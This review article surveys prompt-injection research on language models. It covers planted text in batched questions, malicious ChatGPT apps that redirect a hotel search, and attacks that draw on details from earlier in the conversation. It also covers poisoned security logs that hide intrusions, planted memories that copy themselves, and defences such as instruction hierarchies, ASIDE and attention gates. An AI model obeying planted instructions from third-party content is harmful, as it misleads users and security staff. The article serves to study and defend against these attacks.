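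The study didn't test neutral filler text, but the content attacks provide a similar comparison because they also add a sentence or two to the prompt. Under them, GPT-4o's mathematics accuracy only fell from 92.0 to 90.3 percent, so extra text can't explain the drop to 24.6 percent under reasoning attacks. Some of that drop comes from format, since a correct sum written in binary counts as wrong, though the person who asked still couldn't use the answer.

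More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Yue and Yao suspect this is because such models follow instructions better, wherever the instructions come from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception: its accuracy was high, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. No model refused an attacked batch or warned anyone about it. When an attack failed, the model ignored the attacker's instruction and answered normally.

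Planted instructions succeeded less often on most models when they were openly offensive. When the instruction was to add hate speech, success fell to 30.9 percent on GPT-4o and 10.1 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it stayed at 95.1 percent on DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models had evidently learned to avoid certain content, but not to ignore instructions in one person's question when answering another's.

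Planted text worked best in the first question of the batch on every model for which Yue and Yao report positions. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moving it from the first question to the middle lowered the attack's success rate by up to 27 percentage points. The causal mask may partly explain this, because it lets text in the first question affect how the model processes all the later ones, but not the reverse. But the last question also worked better than the middle, which the mask doesn't explain. Yue and Yao think the models learned in training to expect important instructions at the beginning or end of a prompt.

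Larger batches gave little protection. With ten questions in a batch instead of five, the attack's success rate fell by four to five points on the two smallest models and hardly at all on most of the others. One sentence could therefore change the answers given to nine other people almost as reliably as those given to four.

The defensive instruction told the model to treat every question as if it came from a different user and to ignore anything aimed at the whole batch. It nearly eliminated the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and halved it on GPT-4o. Yue and Yao then added planted text claiming that all the questions came from the same person, which undid most of the benefit on GPT-4o but almost none on Claude. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, but it reasoned only about the problems, not the defence.

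A second defence used the model's internal activations and left the prompt unchanged. Yue and Yao trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to tell attacked batches from clean ones. It used only the last layer's vector at the last token. On two small open models, its accuracy was 94 to 98 percent when its training had included the same attack instructions, and more than 92 percent when the instructions were new. A service could use such a probe to pick out suspicious batches and answer their questions one by one.

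All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same prompts. Batching remains a concern for newer models. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the questions surrounding a request can also change whether a model refuses it.

### Interference heads

A probe can detect an attack without showing which parts of the model carry its effect. To find those parts, Yue and Yao used activation patching on Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by one word. The planted instruction applied to every answer in the batch in the attacked version, but only to the answer to its own question in the harmless version. Both versions ended with a finished answer to the first question, which someone other than the attacker had asked.

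At that point, the two versions lead to different next tokens. In the attacked version, the model starts to write the planted addition, whose first token we can call *a*. In the harmless version, it goes on to the second answer, which starts with token *b*. Yue and Yao recorded the output of every attention head on the harmless version. They then ran the attacked version again and again, each time replacing the output of one head with its recorded counterpart. If P is a token's probability before the replacement and P′ its probability after, the head's score is

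score = ½ × [ (P′(b) − P(b)) / P(b) + (P(a) − P′(a)) / P′(a) ]

Suppose that replacing one head's output lowers the probability of *a* from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of *b* from 0.1 to 0.3. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the score is 1.5. A head scores 0 if replacing its output changes neither probability.

A handful of heads, which Yue and Yao call interference heads, scored far above the rest across different instructions and both kinds of question. These heads put most of their attention on the planted instruction. The replacement also changed what the model was about to write, which matters because attention weights alone would be weak evidence.

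The experiment was small, covering one model with 3 billion parameters, five content attacks and 100 batches. The score measures relative change, so a head can do well by raising the probability of *b* from almost zero to slightly more. Nobody has shown that these heads only do harm. An honest operator might also want a rule applied to every answer, and the same heads may well make that possible. Yue and Yao expect that separating the harmful function from the useful one will be the hard part of any defence based on this finding.

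### Apps that share a chat

The context of a batch lasts only until the model has written the answers, but a chat's context grows with every turn, so planted text can affect a request the user makes much later.

ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, are programs by outside developers that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. There were 888 of them by May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share its context, so the model can find a flight with one app and enter it in a calendar with another. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, tested what a dishonest app could do in a shared context. They built two apps, a malicious one that finds tourist attractions and an honest one that searches for hotels.

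The user first asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo and gets a genuine list. At the same time, the app uses a standard platform function to write a false message into the shared context that the user is really going to Osaka. When the user later asks for a hotel, the model correctly calls the hotel app but searches in Osaka. The hotel app works correctly, but returns hotels in the wrong city because of that search.

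Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of the wrong party. The malicious app has no access to the hotel app. In a second version, the planted message made the model call the hotel app immediately, before the user had asked for a hotel. An immediate call would matter more with an app that can confirm bookings or send messages, but the user is also more likely to notice it.

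Wang and her co-authors tried both versions on six models available in ChatGPT in May 2026, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and both worked on all six. They had to reword the message for GPT-5.2 Thinking because the platform presented it to that model as if the user had written it. They ran several fresh chats for each model and version but don't report how many or give a success rate, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

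How the text arrived also made a difference. GPT-5.5 Thinking acted on messages from an app and on text in an app's description of its own tools. Text planted in one form of tool result also reached the model, but the model resisted every variant that Wang and colleagues tried.

The researchers used their own accounts and never published the malicious app. A real attacker would have to get past OpenAI's review of new apps. Wang and colleagues argue that this review would be a weak barrier, because an app can fetch its message text from the developer's server after approval. They also found undocumented options that hid an app's message from the user and gave it the same priority as system text, although the basic attack didn't need them.

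Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI classified it as outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. In May, every connected app could still access the function and the undocumented options. The researchers think the underlying fault is that the apps share one context with nothing to separate them.

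### An attacker who has read the conversation

In the hotel case, the planted text came before the user's request. Text that arrives later can also help an attacker who knows what the user has already discussed. If a user has told an assistant about a failed bank transfer, a later message that presents a fraudulent payment as the missing step in that transfer may seem more plausible than one unrelated to the conversation.

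In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can read the earlier conversation but not change it, and who can plant one message in something the agent reads. Their system picks a detail from the conversation, such as a deadline or a failed task, and writes the message around it. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do banking, travel and office tasks while planted text contains instructions to do something else. On Qwen3.5-27B, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 20.3 percent of the time and ContextLure 33.8 percent. The largest gain was in banking, from 52.3 to 74.7 percent.

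It would be a mistake to credit the whole gain to the conversation. ContextLure also rewrites its messages to sound urgent or important, and a separate comparison tested the two parts individually:

| Planted text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The default attack | 24.6% |
| With a detail from the conversation, no rewriting | 29.5% |
| With rewriting, no detail from the conversation | 38.0% |
| With both | 44.6% |

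The detail added five to seven points and the rewriting added 13 to 15, so most of the gain came from persuasive wording. ChatInject, an older attack that abuses the format of chat messages, reached 32.3 percent in the main test on Qwen3.5-27B, almost as much as ContextLure.

The threat is also narrower than the headline figures suggest. The attacker has to be able to read someone else's conversation, perhaps through a malicious plug-in or a compromised search system. The study's conversations were synthetic and only five messages long. Five defences cut the combined attack's success rate from 44.6 percent to between 6.2 and 27.6 percent. The most effective was a detector for planted text, but the agent still finished only 28.2 percent of the users' own tasks with it.

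### Text planted in security logs

Some text reaches the context long after an attacker wrote it. Companies log the traffic to their servers, and security staff increasingly ask language models to summarise those logs. An intruder writes part of the logs by attacking, since the server records the addresses the intruder requested and the usernames the intruder tried. Text planted in one of those fields stays in storage until an analyst asks the model a harmless question about what happened.

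In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The text was meant to hide an intrusion, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. It succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average and 88.2 percent at most. Text spread over several entries, which defeats filters that check entries one at a time, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4 percent.

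The task given to the model matters a great deal. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, now an old model, on three tasks: classifying log entries as malicious or harmless, summarising them, and recommending a response. Each test included 120 records of real types of attack, all carrying planted text. Text that bluntly ordered the model to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, but text that falsely claimed to speak for the security team did so 68 percent of the time when the system had no defences.

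Summaries were easier to corrupt. Planted text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded in 96 percent of cases. The corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They hardly ever called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for that claim would have missed nearly every one. The model's ordinary errors can't account for this, because another kind of planted text, disguised as encoded data, succeeded in 0 percent of cases on the same task under the same rules.

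Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of a model from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92 percent of the time on classification, but the actual rate with GPT-4o mini was 0 percent. This suggests that findings about which planted text works can go out of date quickly.

The choice of model matters as much as the task. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to repair faults. When the agents were free to act, the share of trials in which they ran the exact command planted in the logs ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling them not to carry out repairs reduced the rate to 0 for most models, but Llama still ran the command in 30.0 percent of trials.

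### Memory that carries text into later chats

Starting a new chat gives the model a fresh context, which should keep out text planted in earlier chats. Memory features weaken this protection because they add facts and preferences saved from one chat to the context of later ones. Unlike a poisoned cache, memory puts the attacker's text into the model's context again.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a 2024 security blog post, describes a conversation in which the user referred ChatGPT to a shared Google document containing planted text. ChatGPT saved several false memories about the user from that text, then recalled and used them in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages failed at first and later worked only some of the time. ChatGPT displayed a short notice that it had updated its memory, and the user could click on it to see what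 had changed. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, much as it later declined the report about apps.

Businesses have since tried the same thing on the public. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, Microsoft's security researchers found dozens of companies whose web pages used "Summarize with AI" buttons to insert hidden instructions into AI assistants' memory, aiming to skew later recommendations in the companies' favour. This evidence doesn't establish how many of the attempts changed anyone's answers.

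In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether the assistant stores a planted memory, whether the system retrieves it in a later chat, and whether it then affects the answer. GPT-5.5 stored planted false preferences or beliefs in 99.8 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2 percent. When the planted memory was meant to influence later actions, such as how an agent handles files, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent.

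They also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 produced the intended memory on each site. All 25 had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that successful attacks carried over to real products, but it isn't the success rate for attacks in general.

Whether a stored memory affects later answers depends mostly on the subject of the new chat. A false memory about hotels, for example, would mainly affect people who later ask about travel. In conversations related to the planted memory, the system retrieved it 90 to 95 percent of the time, and once retrieved, it affected the answers in 42 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model. In unrelated conversations, the system retrieved it 3 to 8 percent of the time, and it affected 0 to 6 percent of the answers when it was in the context. The full attack, from the document to the altered answer, succeeded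 at most 1 percent of the time in unrelated conversations and at most 5 percent in unrelated agent tasks.

These figures come from a system in which a separate model selects the relevant memories. Pulipaka and colleagues say that ChatGPT instead puts every stored memory into the context. In that design, planted text is also present in unrelated chats, and the only remaining protection is the model's tendency to disregard it.

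An optimised warning in the system text cut the rate at which the model Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs from 95.0 to 6.2 percent. When Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the planted text to the warning, the rate rose to 64.6 percent. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate with the same warning was 0 percent for both versions of the planted text.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested whether planted text could affect an agent's later tasks through its memory. They planted text in one tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context with only the memory carried over. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used one of five memory systems. The planted text changed at least one later task in 15 to 46 percent of these series, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range was 30 to 71 percent.

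Even when the text was retrieved back into the context, the attack often failed. With untuned text, only about a quarter of the tasks that retrieved it went wrong on four of the systems, and 14 percent on the fifth. On four of the five, the text sometimes affected tasks outside the area it was written for. For example, text aimed at banking could change what the agent did in another kind of task. These effects were rarer than those within the same area, which agrees with the results of Pulipaka and colleagues.

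Ordinary use weakens the attack because it adds harmless conversations to the memory. When the memory already held about 50 of them, tuned text changed at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none on one system. But an assistant does many tasks, so on the system with the 5.3 percent rate, 45 percent of the task series still contained at least one affected task.

Planted text can also multiply. If an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, which contains the attacker's instruction in a new form. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, and deleting the original memory would not remove them.

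### How long the text lasts and who can see it

The cases differ in how long a victim stays exposed and in what a victim could notice.

| Case | Who shares the context | How long the planted text lasts | What changed | Could the victim see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch prompting (Yue and Yao) | Strangers in the same batch | One call to the model | Links added, answers wrong | An added link, yes. A wrong sum, only by checking it |
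| ChatGPT apps (Wang and colleagues) | A user and the connected apps | The rest of the chat | The city in a hotel search | The wrong city, but not which app caused it |
| Agent tasks (Han and colleagues) | A user and whoever wrote the material the agent reads | The rest of the task | The agent's actions | Only by reviewing those actions |
| Security logs (Karanjai and colleagues) | An analyst and the intruder | As long as the company keeps the log | Summaries and alerts | Only by reading the raw log |
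| Memory (Embrace The Red) | A user and the author of a document | Until someone deletes the memory | Answers in later chats | A notice when ChatGPT saved it |

Even people who notice an error may not trace it to the attacker. A traveller who sees that the hotels are in Osaka will probably blame the hotel app or assume that the model made a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that this confusion makes people less likely to report the problem as an attack.

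The user's own task can also succeed, which makes the attack even harder to notice because the user has no failure to look into. Han and colleagues measured how often the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. On Qwen3.5-27B, ContextLure raised that share from 5.2 to 16.3 percent of runs. Similarly, Pulipaka and colleagues found that text planted in memory worked best when it resembled a useful preference or requirement. If an assistant's memory falsely records that its user likes a certain brand of drink, the user will just see that brand among the suggestions for a shopping list.

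## First view: the shared context has no boundary between sources

Many security researchers blame prompt injection on the design of language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it should work on in one sequence, and the same layers process both. On this view, attacks work because nothing in the design prevents the material from acting as instructions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and explained it this way. Until then, researchers had mostly studied people who typed hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues instead hid instructions from the user on a web page and found that they affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They compared a language model to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary language. If any sentence can act as a program, letting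 a model process a stranger's web page is like letting a computer run a stranger's code.

### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem in the 1990s. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and many sites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor could type something that the database treated as part of the command, an attack known as SQL injection. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine parses the command before filling in the blanks, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

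The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model has no such difference to enforce, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data in the prompt, is an attempt to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

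David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, the kind of flaw behind the misdirected hotel search in ChatGPT, but David C advises them to assume they can't fix this flaw in a language model and to limit the damage it can do.

Role tags mark the boundaries between turns, but not between sources within a turn. Penman (2026) notes in *Semantic Overlays* that attackers cannot forge the special role tokens, because the software that turns text into tokens keeps them out of message contents. Even so, an honest article and a hostile comment below it share one tag when they appear in the same turn.

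### Reading a message in order to check it

Wang and colleagues compare ChatGPT's shared chats with operating systems, which have kept mutually untrusted programs apart for decades. They argue that even if the platform gave every app its own context, the apps' results would still have to return to the main conversation, and something would have to check them first.

When one app on an Android phone sends a message to another, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks which app is sending it, where it is going, how large it is and whether the sender has permission. The kernel never interprets the contents, so nothing in them can affect its decision.

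A language model can't check text in this way. Suppose a booking app returns a list of hotels in Osaka, with a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. The remark could be a helpful note or planted text, and only its meaning can help the model tell which. To judge the meaning, the model has to take the remark into its context, where it can affect the judgement. Wang and colleagues write that "the act of inspection is indistinguishable from the act of consumption". Using a second model to check the text doesn't help much, since that model has to read it too.

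This argument shows that a checking model is always exposed to attack, but not that an attack will succeed. People also have to read a fraudulent letter to recognise it, and many do recognise it. But unlike the kernel, the model can't guarantee that no message will change its decision.

### A proof, and what it assumes

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalised this view as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They start from a flaw in ordinary computers, which store programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends data that the processor runs as code. Chip makers responded in the early 2000s with the no-execute bit, which marks regions of memory that the processor must not run as code. Attackers then learned to chain together pieces of code already in the program. The limit Petrov and colleagues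 found on prefixes leaves a similar opening, because planted text can trigger behaviours the model already has.

Pant and colleagues present a theorem about decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning should never change such a decision. They argue that no model can guarantee this if it processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way, with no permanent mark on either.

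Their argument has two main steps. The first concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's vectors. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Single tokens clearly overlap, because a word like "the" starts with the same vector in a system prompt and on a web page. With three common tokenizers, 62 to 82 percent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

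Second, training covers a finite number of wordings, and good behaviour on those can't guarantee good behaviour on the unlimited number of others an attacker could choose.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attacks must work. Two small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused to comply with any of five attacks. The second step would also apply to a spam filter or anything else that learns from examples. The first step is weaker inside the model than at its input, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for deeper vectors instead of proving it. Those vectors carry information about a token's surroundings, which could reveal where the token came from.

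### Scoring the separation of instructions from data

How well a particular model separates instructions from data is a question for measurement. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function *g*(*s*, *d*) that takes a task *s* and some data *d* and gives a probability distribution over answers. They add a short, unrelated request *x* to one input or the other and compare the results:

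sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

*D* measures how different the two distributions are, and the score is its average over many combinations of task, data and request. An ideal model carries out *x* when it is part of the task and treats it only as material when it is part of the data, so the distributions should differ greatly. A model that joins its two inputs end to end receives the same string both times and scores 0.

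Since the full distributions are too large to compare, Zverev and colleagues built a test set called SEP, with 9,160 items that each have a giveaway word. In one item, the task is to say whether a paragraph about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative. The added request asks what a group of crows is called, and the giveaway is "murder". A model that only classifies the paragraph has no reason to write that word, while a model that answers the question almost certainly will. This gives two scores that need nothing except the model's answers:

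separation = (items where the word appears with *x* in the task but not with *x* in the data) / (items where it appears with *x* in the task)

utility = (items where the word appears with *x* in the task) / (all items)

GPT-4 had a utility of 83.3 percent and a separation of 20.8 percent. Of every 100 requests, it answered about 83 when they were in the task, and about 66 of those 83 when they were in the data instead.

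| Model | Separation, then utility | With the best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8%, 83.3% | 95.3%, 96.6% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2%, 36.7% | 92.4%, 15.3% | 95.0%, 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8%, 86.0% | 49.8%, 74.0% | 98.4%, 51.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3%, 84.8% | 30.8%, 86.2% | 97.0%, 69.2% |

Larger or newer models in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two things at once, so they ignore the extra request wherever it appears. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised separation to about 95 percent on average across seven open models, but average utility fell from 67.8 to 50.0 percent.

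The models are all old now. The test was also somewhat unfair to them because it put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, since it helped write the test. The score measures only obedience, so a document that misled the model with false statements, without asking it to do anything, would not lower the score.

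### ASIDE: marking data without using tokens

Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a change to the architecture. A year later, several of them tried one. The method that Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, propose changes the vector that a model looks up for each token before the first layer, which is known as the token's embedding. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

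(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector is as long as the old one and at right angles to it. Data tokens keep the same angles to one another, so the rotation preserves the relationships between words that the model learned earlier. The application marks which text is data, such as every email in an inbox, and nothing an attacker writes in an email can undo the rotation.

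A model has to learn to read rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues took six models that had only been pre-trained and trained all their weights on about 52,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction, some input and a good answer, and none containing an attack. For comparison, they gave the same training to versions without the rotation, which instead had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was the instruction and which was the data.

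Separation was higher with ASIDE on every model, by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 (Mistral 7B). Averaged over the six models, attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for instructions planted in ordinary text and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent for instructions planted in code. On another set of attacks, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent, though it barely changed on Llama 3.1 8B. ASIDE mostly preserved utility, but on Mistral 7B, utility on the SEP measure dropped from 45.0 to 25.3 percent.

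The type of mark mattered. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them, gave almost no improvement on average. To check that the rotation caused the gains, Zverev and colleagues removed it from the planted request's embeddings in a trained ASIDE model, changing nothing else. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often.

In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE's rotation, a probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly before the first layer. Without the rotation, probes could do this reliably only after several layers. An ordinary transformer therefore does develop some internal distinction between instructions and data, which the NCSC's account leaves out, but it has to derive that distinction from the context.

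ASIDE clearly marks which text is data, but it doesn't stop that text from influencing the answer. Rotated tokens still pass through the same attention heads, and the model still has to learn what the mark means from a finite set of examples. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early way to avoid their theorem's result, but even if an attacker can't forge the mark, the model may not act on it.

### Gates and overlays

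In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model, and tested it on harder tasks. As an agent on AgentDojo, the modified model completed only 10 percent of its tasks because it struggled to produce usable tool calls. On an exam with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 52.1 percent, against 68.3 percent for the original model. The researchers suspect that retraining every weight on short, single-turn examples caused the damage.

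Their own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds learned gates to each attention head. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the exponentiated scores of untrusted tokens. In the earlier worked example, one planted token with a score of 4 took 65 percent of a head's attention from four original tokens. A gate of 0.1 would cut Z_A from 54.6 to 5.5 and the attention share to 16 percent. Because each head has its own gates, a head that picks up instructions can give a web page very little attention while other heads still attend to it. GPT-OSS-20B needs only 18,432 gates, and it scored 67.2 percent on the exam with them.

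Penman also keeps the model's weights fixed but adds a learned correction to the residual stream at the positions of untrusted tokens, in every layer except the first. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised separation from 24.3 to 98.8 percent, while utility stayed at about 93 percent. When Penman used the same data to fine-tune the weights instead, separation was similar but utility fell to between 64 and 80 percent.

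The training examples resembled the SEP test, so the separation score overstates the improvement. But attack success also fell from 12.8 percent to 0 on AgentDojo, whose attacks share almost no wording with the training data. The model still quoted marked passages exactly in all 500 trials, so it had learned to read text without obeying it. The protection was much weaker against attackers with a copy of the weights, who succeeded on 72 percent of the items in one test. That rate fell to 14 percent after Penman trained the correction against such attacks.

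These results support the view that the design matters, since telling a model which text is untrusted, through a channel the attacker can't write to, made a large difference. They are also evidence against the most pessimistic version of that view, that a transformer can't tell instructions from other text at all.

### What architecture leaves unexplained

The shared sequence can't be the whole explanation, because models with broadly the same architecture differ greatly in how easy they are to attack, as the debugging agents that read cloud logs did. Changing only the prompt also raised GPT-4's separation on SEP from 20.8 to 95.3 percent.

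Those who blame the design can reply that a low attack success rate on a fixed test proves little, because an attacker can keep adjusting the text until it works. Shilov and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by taking a standard set of attacks on agents and training a separate model by trial and error to write better ones.

| Model | Success of the fixed attacks | Highest success of the trained attackers |
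|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with attention gates | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

All four looked perfectly safe on the fixed test. Even the gates mostly made attacks require more computation rather than preventing them. An attacker with access to the weights could still succeed on half the cases, using about three times as much computation as against the original model.

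The reply is a good reason to distrust a score of 0 percent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Fine-tuning lowered the highest success rate on GPT-OSS-20B by 12 points without changing the model's architecture. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same kind of training lowered it from 99 to 82 percent. The shared sequence makes prompt injection possible, but it can't explain why one model follows planted text far more often than another. Similarly, the C language does little to prevent buffer overflows, but the number in any one program depends on how carefully people wrote it.

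The mixing can't be removed altogether, either. Pant and colleagues point out that a model that gave untrusted text no attention would be useless, because it couldn't answer questions about an untrusted document. The comparison with the no-execute bit fails here because a processor can display a photograph without running it as code, but a model translating a letter has to understand that "please reply by Friday" is a request.

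Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as a web page that explains how to install a program. Labeling the whole page "data" would be wrong because the model should follow the installation steps, but labeling it all "instruction" would also cover anything an attacker had added between those steps.

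## Second view: models have not been trained well enough to know which text to obey

Researchers who treat prompt injection as a training problem think a language model can learn to recognise an instruction without following it, just as a translator who finds "please reply by Friday" in a client's letter translates the request without replying. They accept that context mixing is unavoidable, but they want to stop the model from acting on instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

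Training sets the weights that attention uses, so it can affect how much attention a planted instruction gets and what the model does after reading it. If training brings the probability of a forbidden outcome down to what it would have been without the planted text, the attacker has gained nothing, even though the model's internal vectors may still differ. Given the web page that mixes genuine installation steps with an attacker's additions, a well-trained model could follow the steps the user asked for and ignore the rest.

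### A ranking of sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege. They proposed that a model should likewise rank instructions by their source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. System text ranks highest, then the user's messages, then the output of tools.

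The rule only matters when instructions conflict. If a booking assistant's system text contains an instruction to write in English and the user asks for a short answer, the assistant can do both. If a guest review contains an instruction to recommend one hotel regardless of the user's budget, that instruction conflicts with the user's request, and the assistant should ignore it.

Wallace and colleagues used synthetic examples of conflicting instructions to teach GPT-3.5 these three levels. They first trained the model to imitate good answers and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer.

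GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but developers still train models to respect a ranking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models now also learn it by accident from ordinary training data. Much of that data consists of earlier conversations with role tags, in which models nearly always obeyed the system text. A new model trained on those conversations learns to trust system text more than tool output.

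Three levels may be too few for a product with a platform owner, an operator, a user and several tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five. It borrows a "no write up" rule from computer security, which forbids a lower-level source from changing anything a higher level controls. The training also penalises some violations more than others, because a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules does more damage than a violation between levels near the bottom.

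### Training on a right answer and a wrong one

An earlier defence called StruQ trained models to give the right answer to prompts that contained planted instructions. Training of this kind shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues added the wrong answer in *SecAlign* (2024). Each of their training examples has three parts:

- *x*, a prompt with an instruction planted in its data
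- *y_w*, an answer to the user's real request
- *y_l*, an answer that carries out the planted instruction

For the hotel reviews, *y_w* would be an honest summary and *y_l* an advertisement for Hotel D. The rule about which text to obey determines which answer is better, so software can build the examples from existing collections of instructions without anyone judging the answers.

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

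L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a particular answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely than it was before training, or the wrong answer becomes less likely.

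Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the honest summary and makes the advertisement a thousand times less likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.38. Making the advertisement less likely contributes ten times as much as making the summary more likely, so the model can achieve most of the reduction by learning which responses to avoid.

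Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five models against three attacks with fixed wording and three that use optimisation, in which a program keeps adjusting the planted text until it works. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign cut the success of both kinds of attack to nearly zero, then breaks the defence with attacks designed around the model's architecture. A follow-up, Meta SecAlign, applied an improved version to an open model with 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues describe it as more robust than the commercial defences of the time, especially for agents.

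These results don't completely separate the effects of training from those of design. SecAlign also puts special markers around the data, and a filter removes any copies of those markers from untrusted text so that an attacker can't forge them. The model learns to use the markers to tell which text to obey, so the training depends on software to add them.

### Training on the clean and attacked prompts together

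Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model directly on the comparison between a prompt with planted text and the same prompt without it. Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT in 2025 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests from its own user. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapted it to planted text in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

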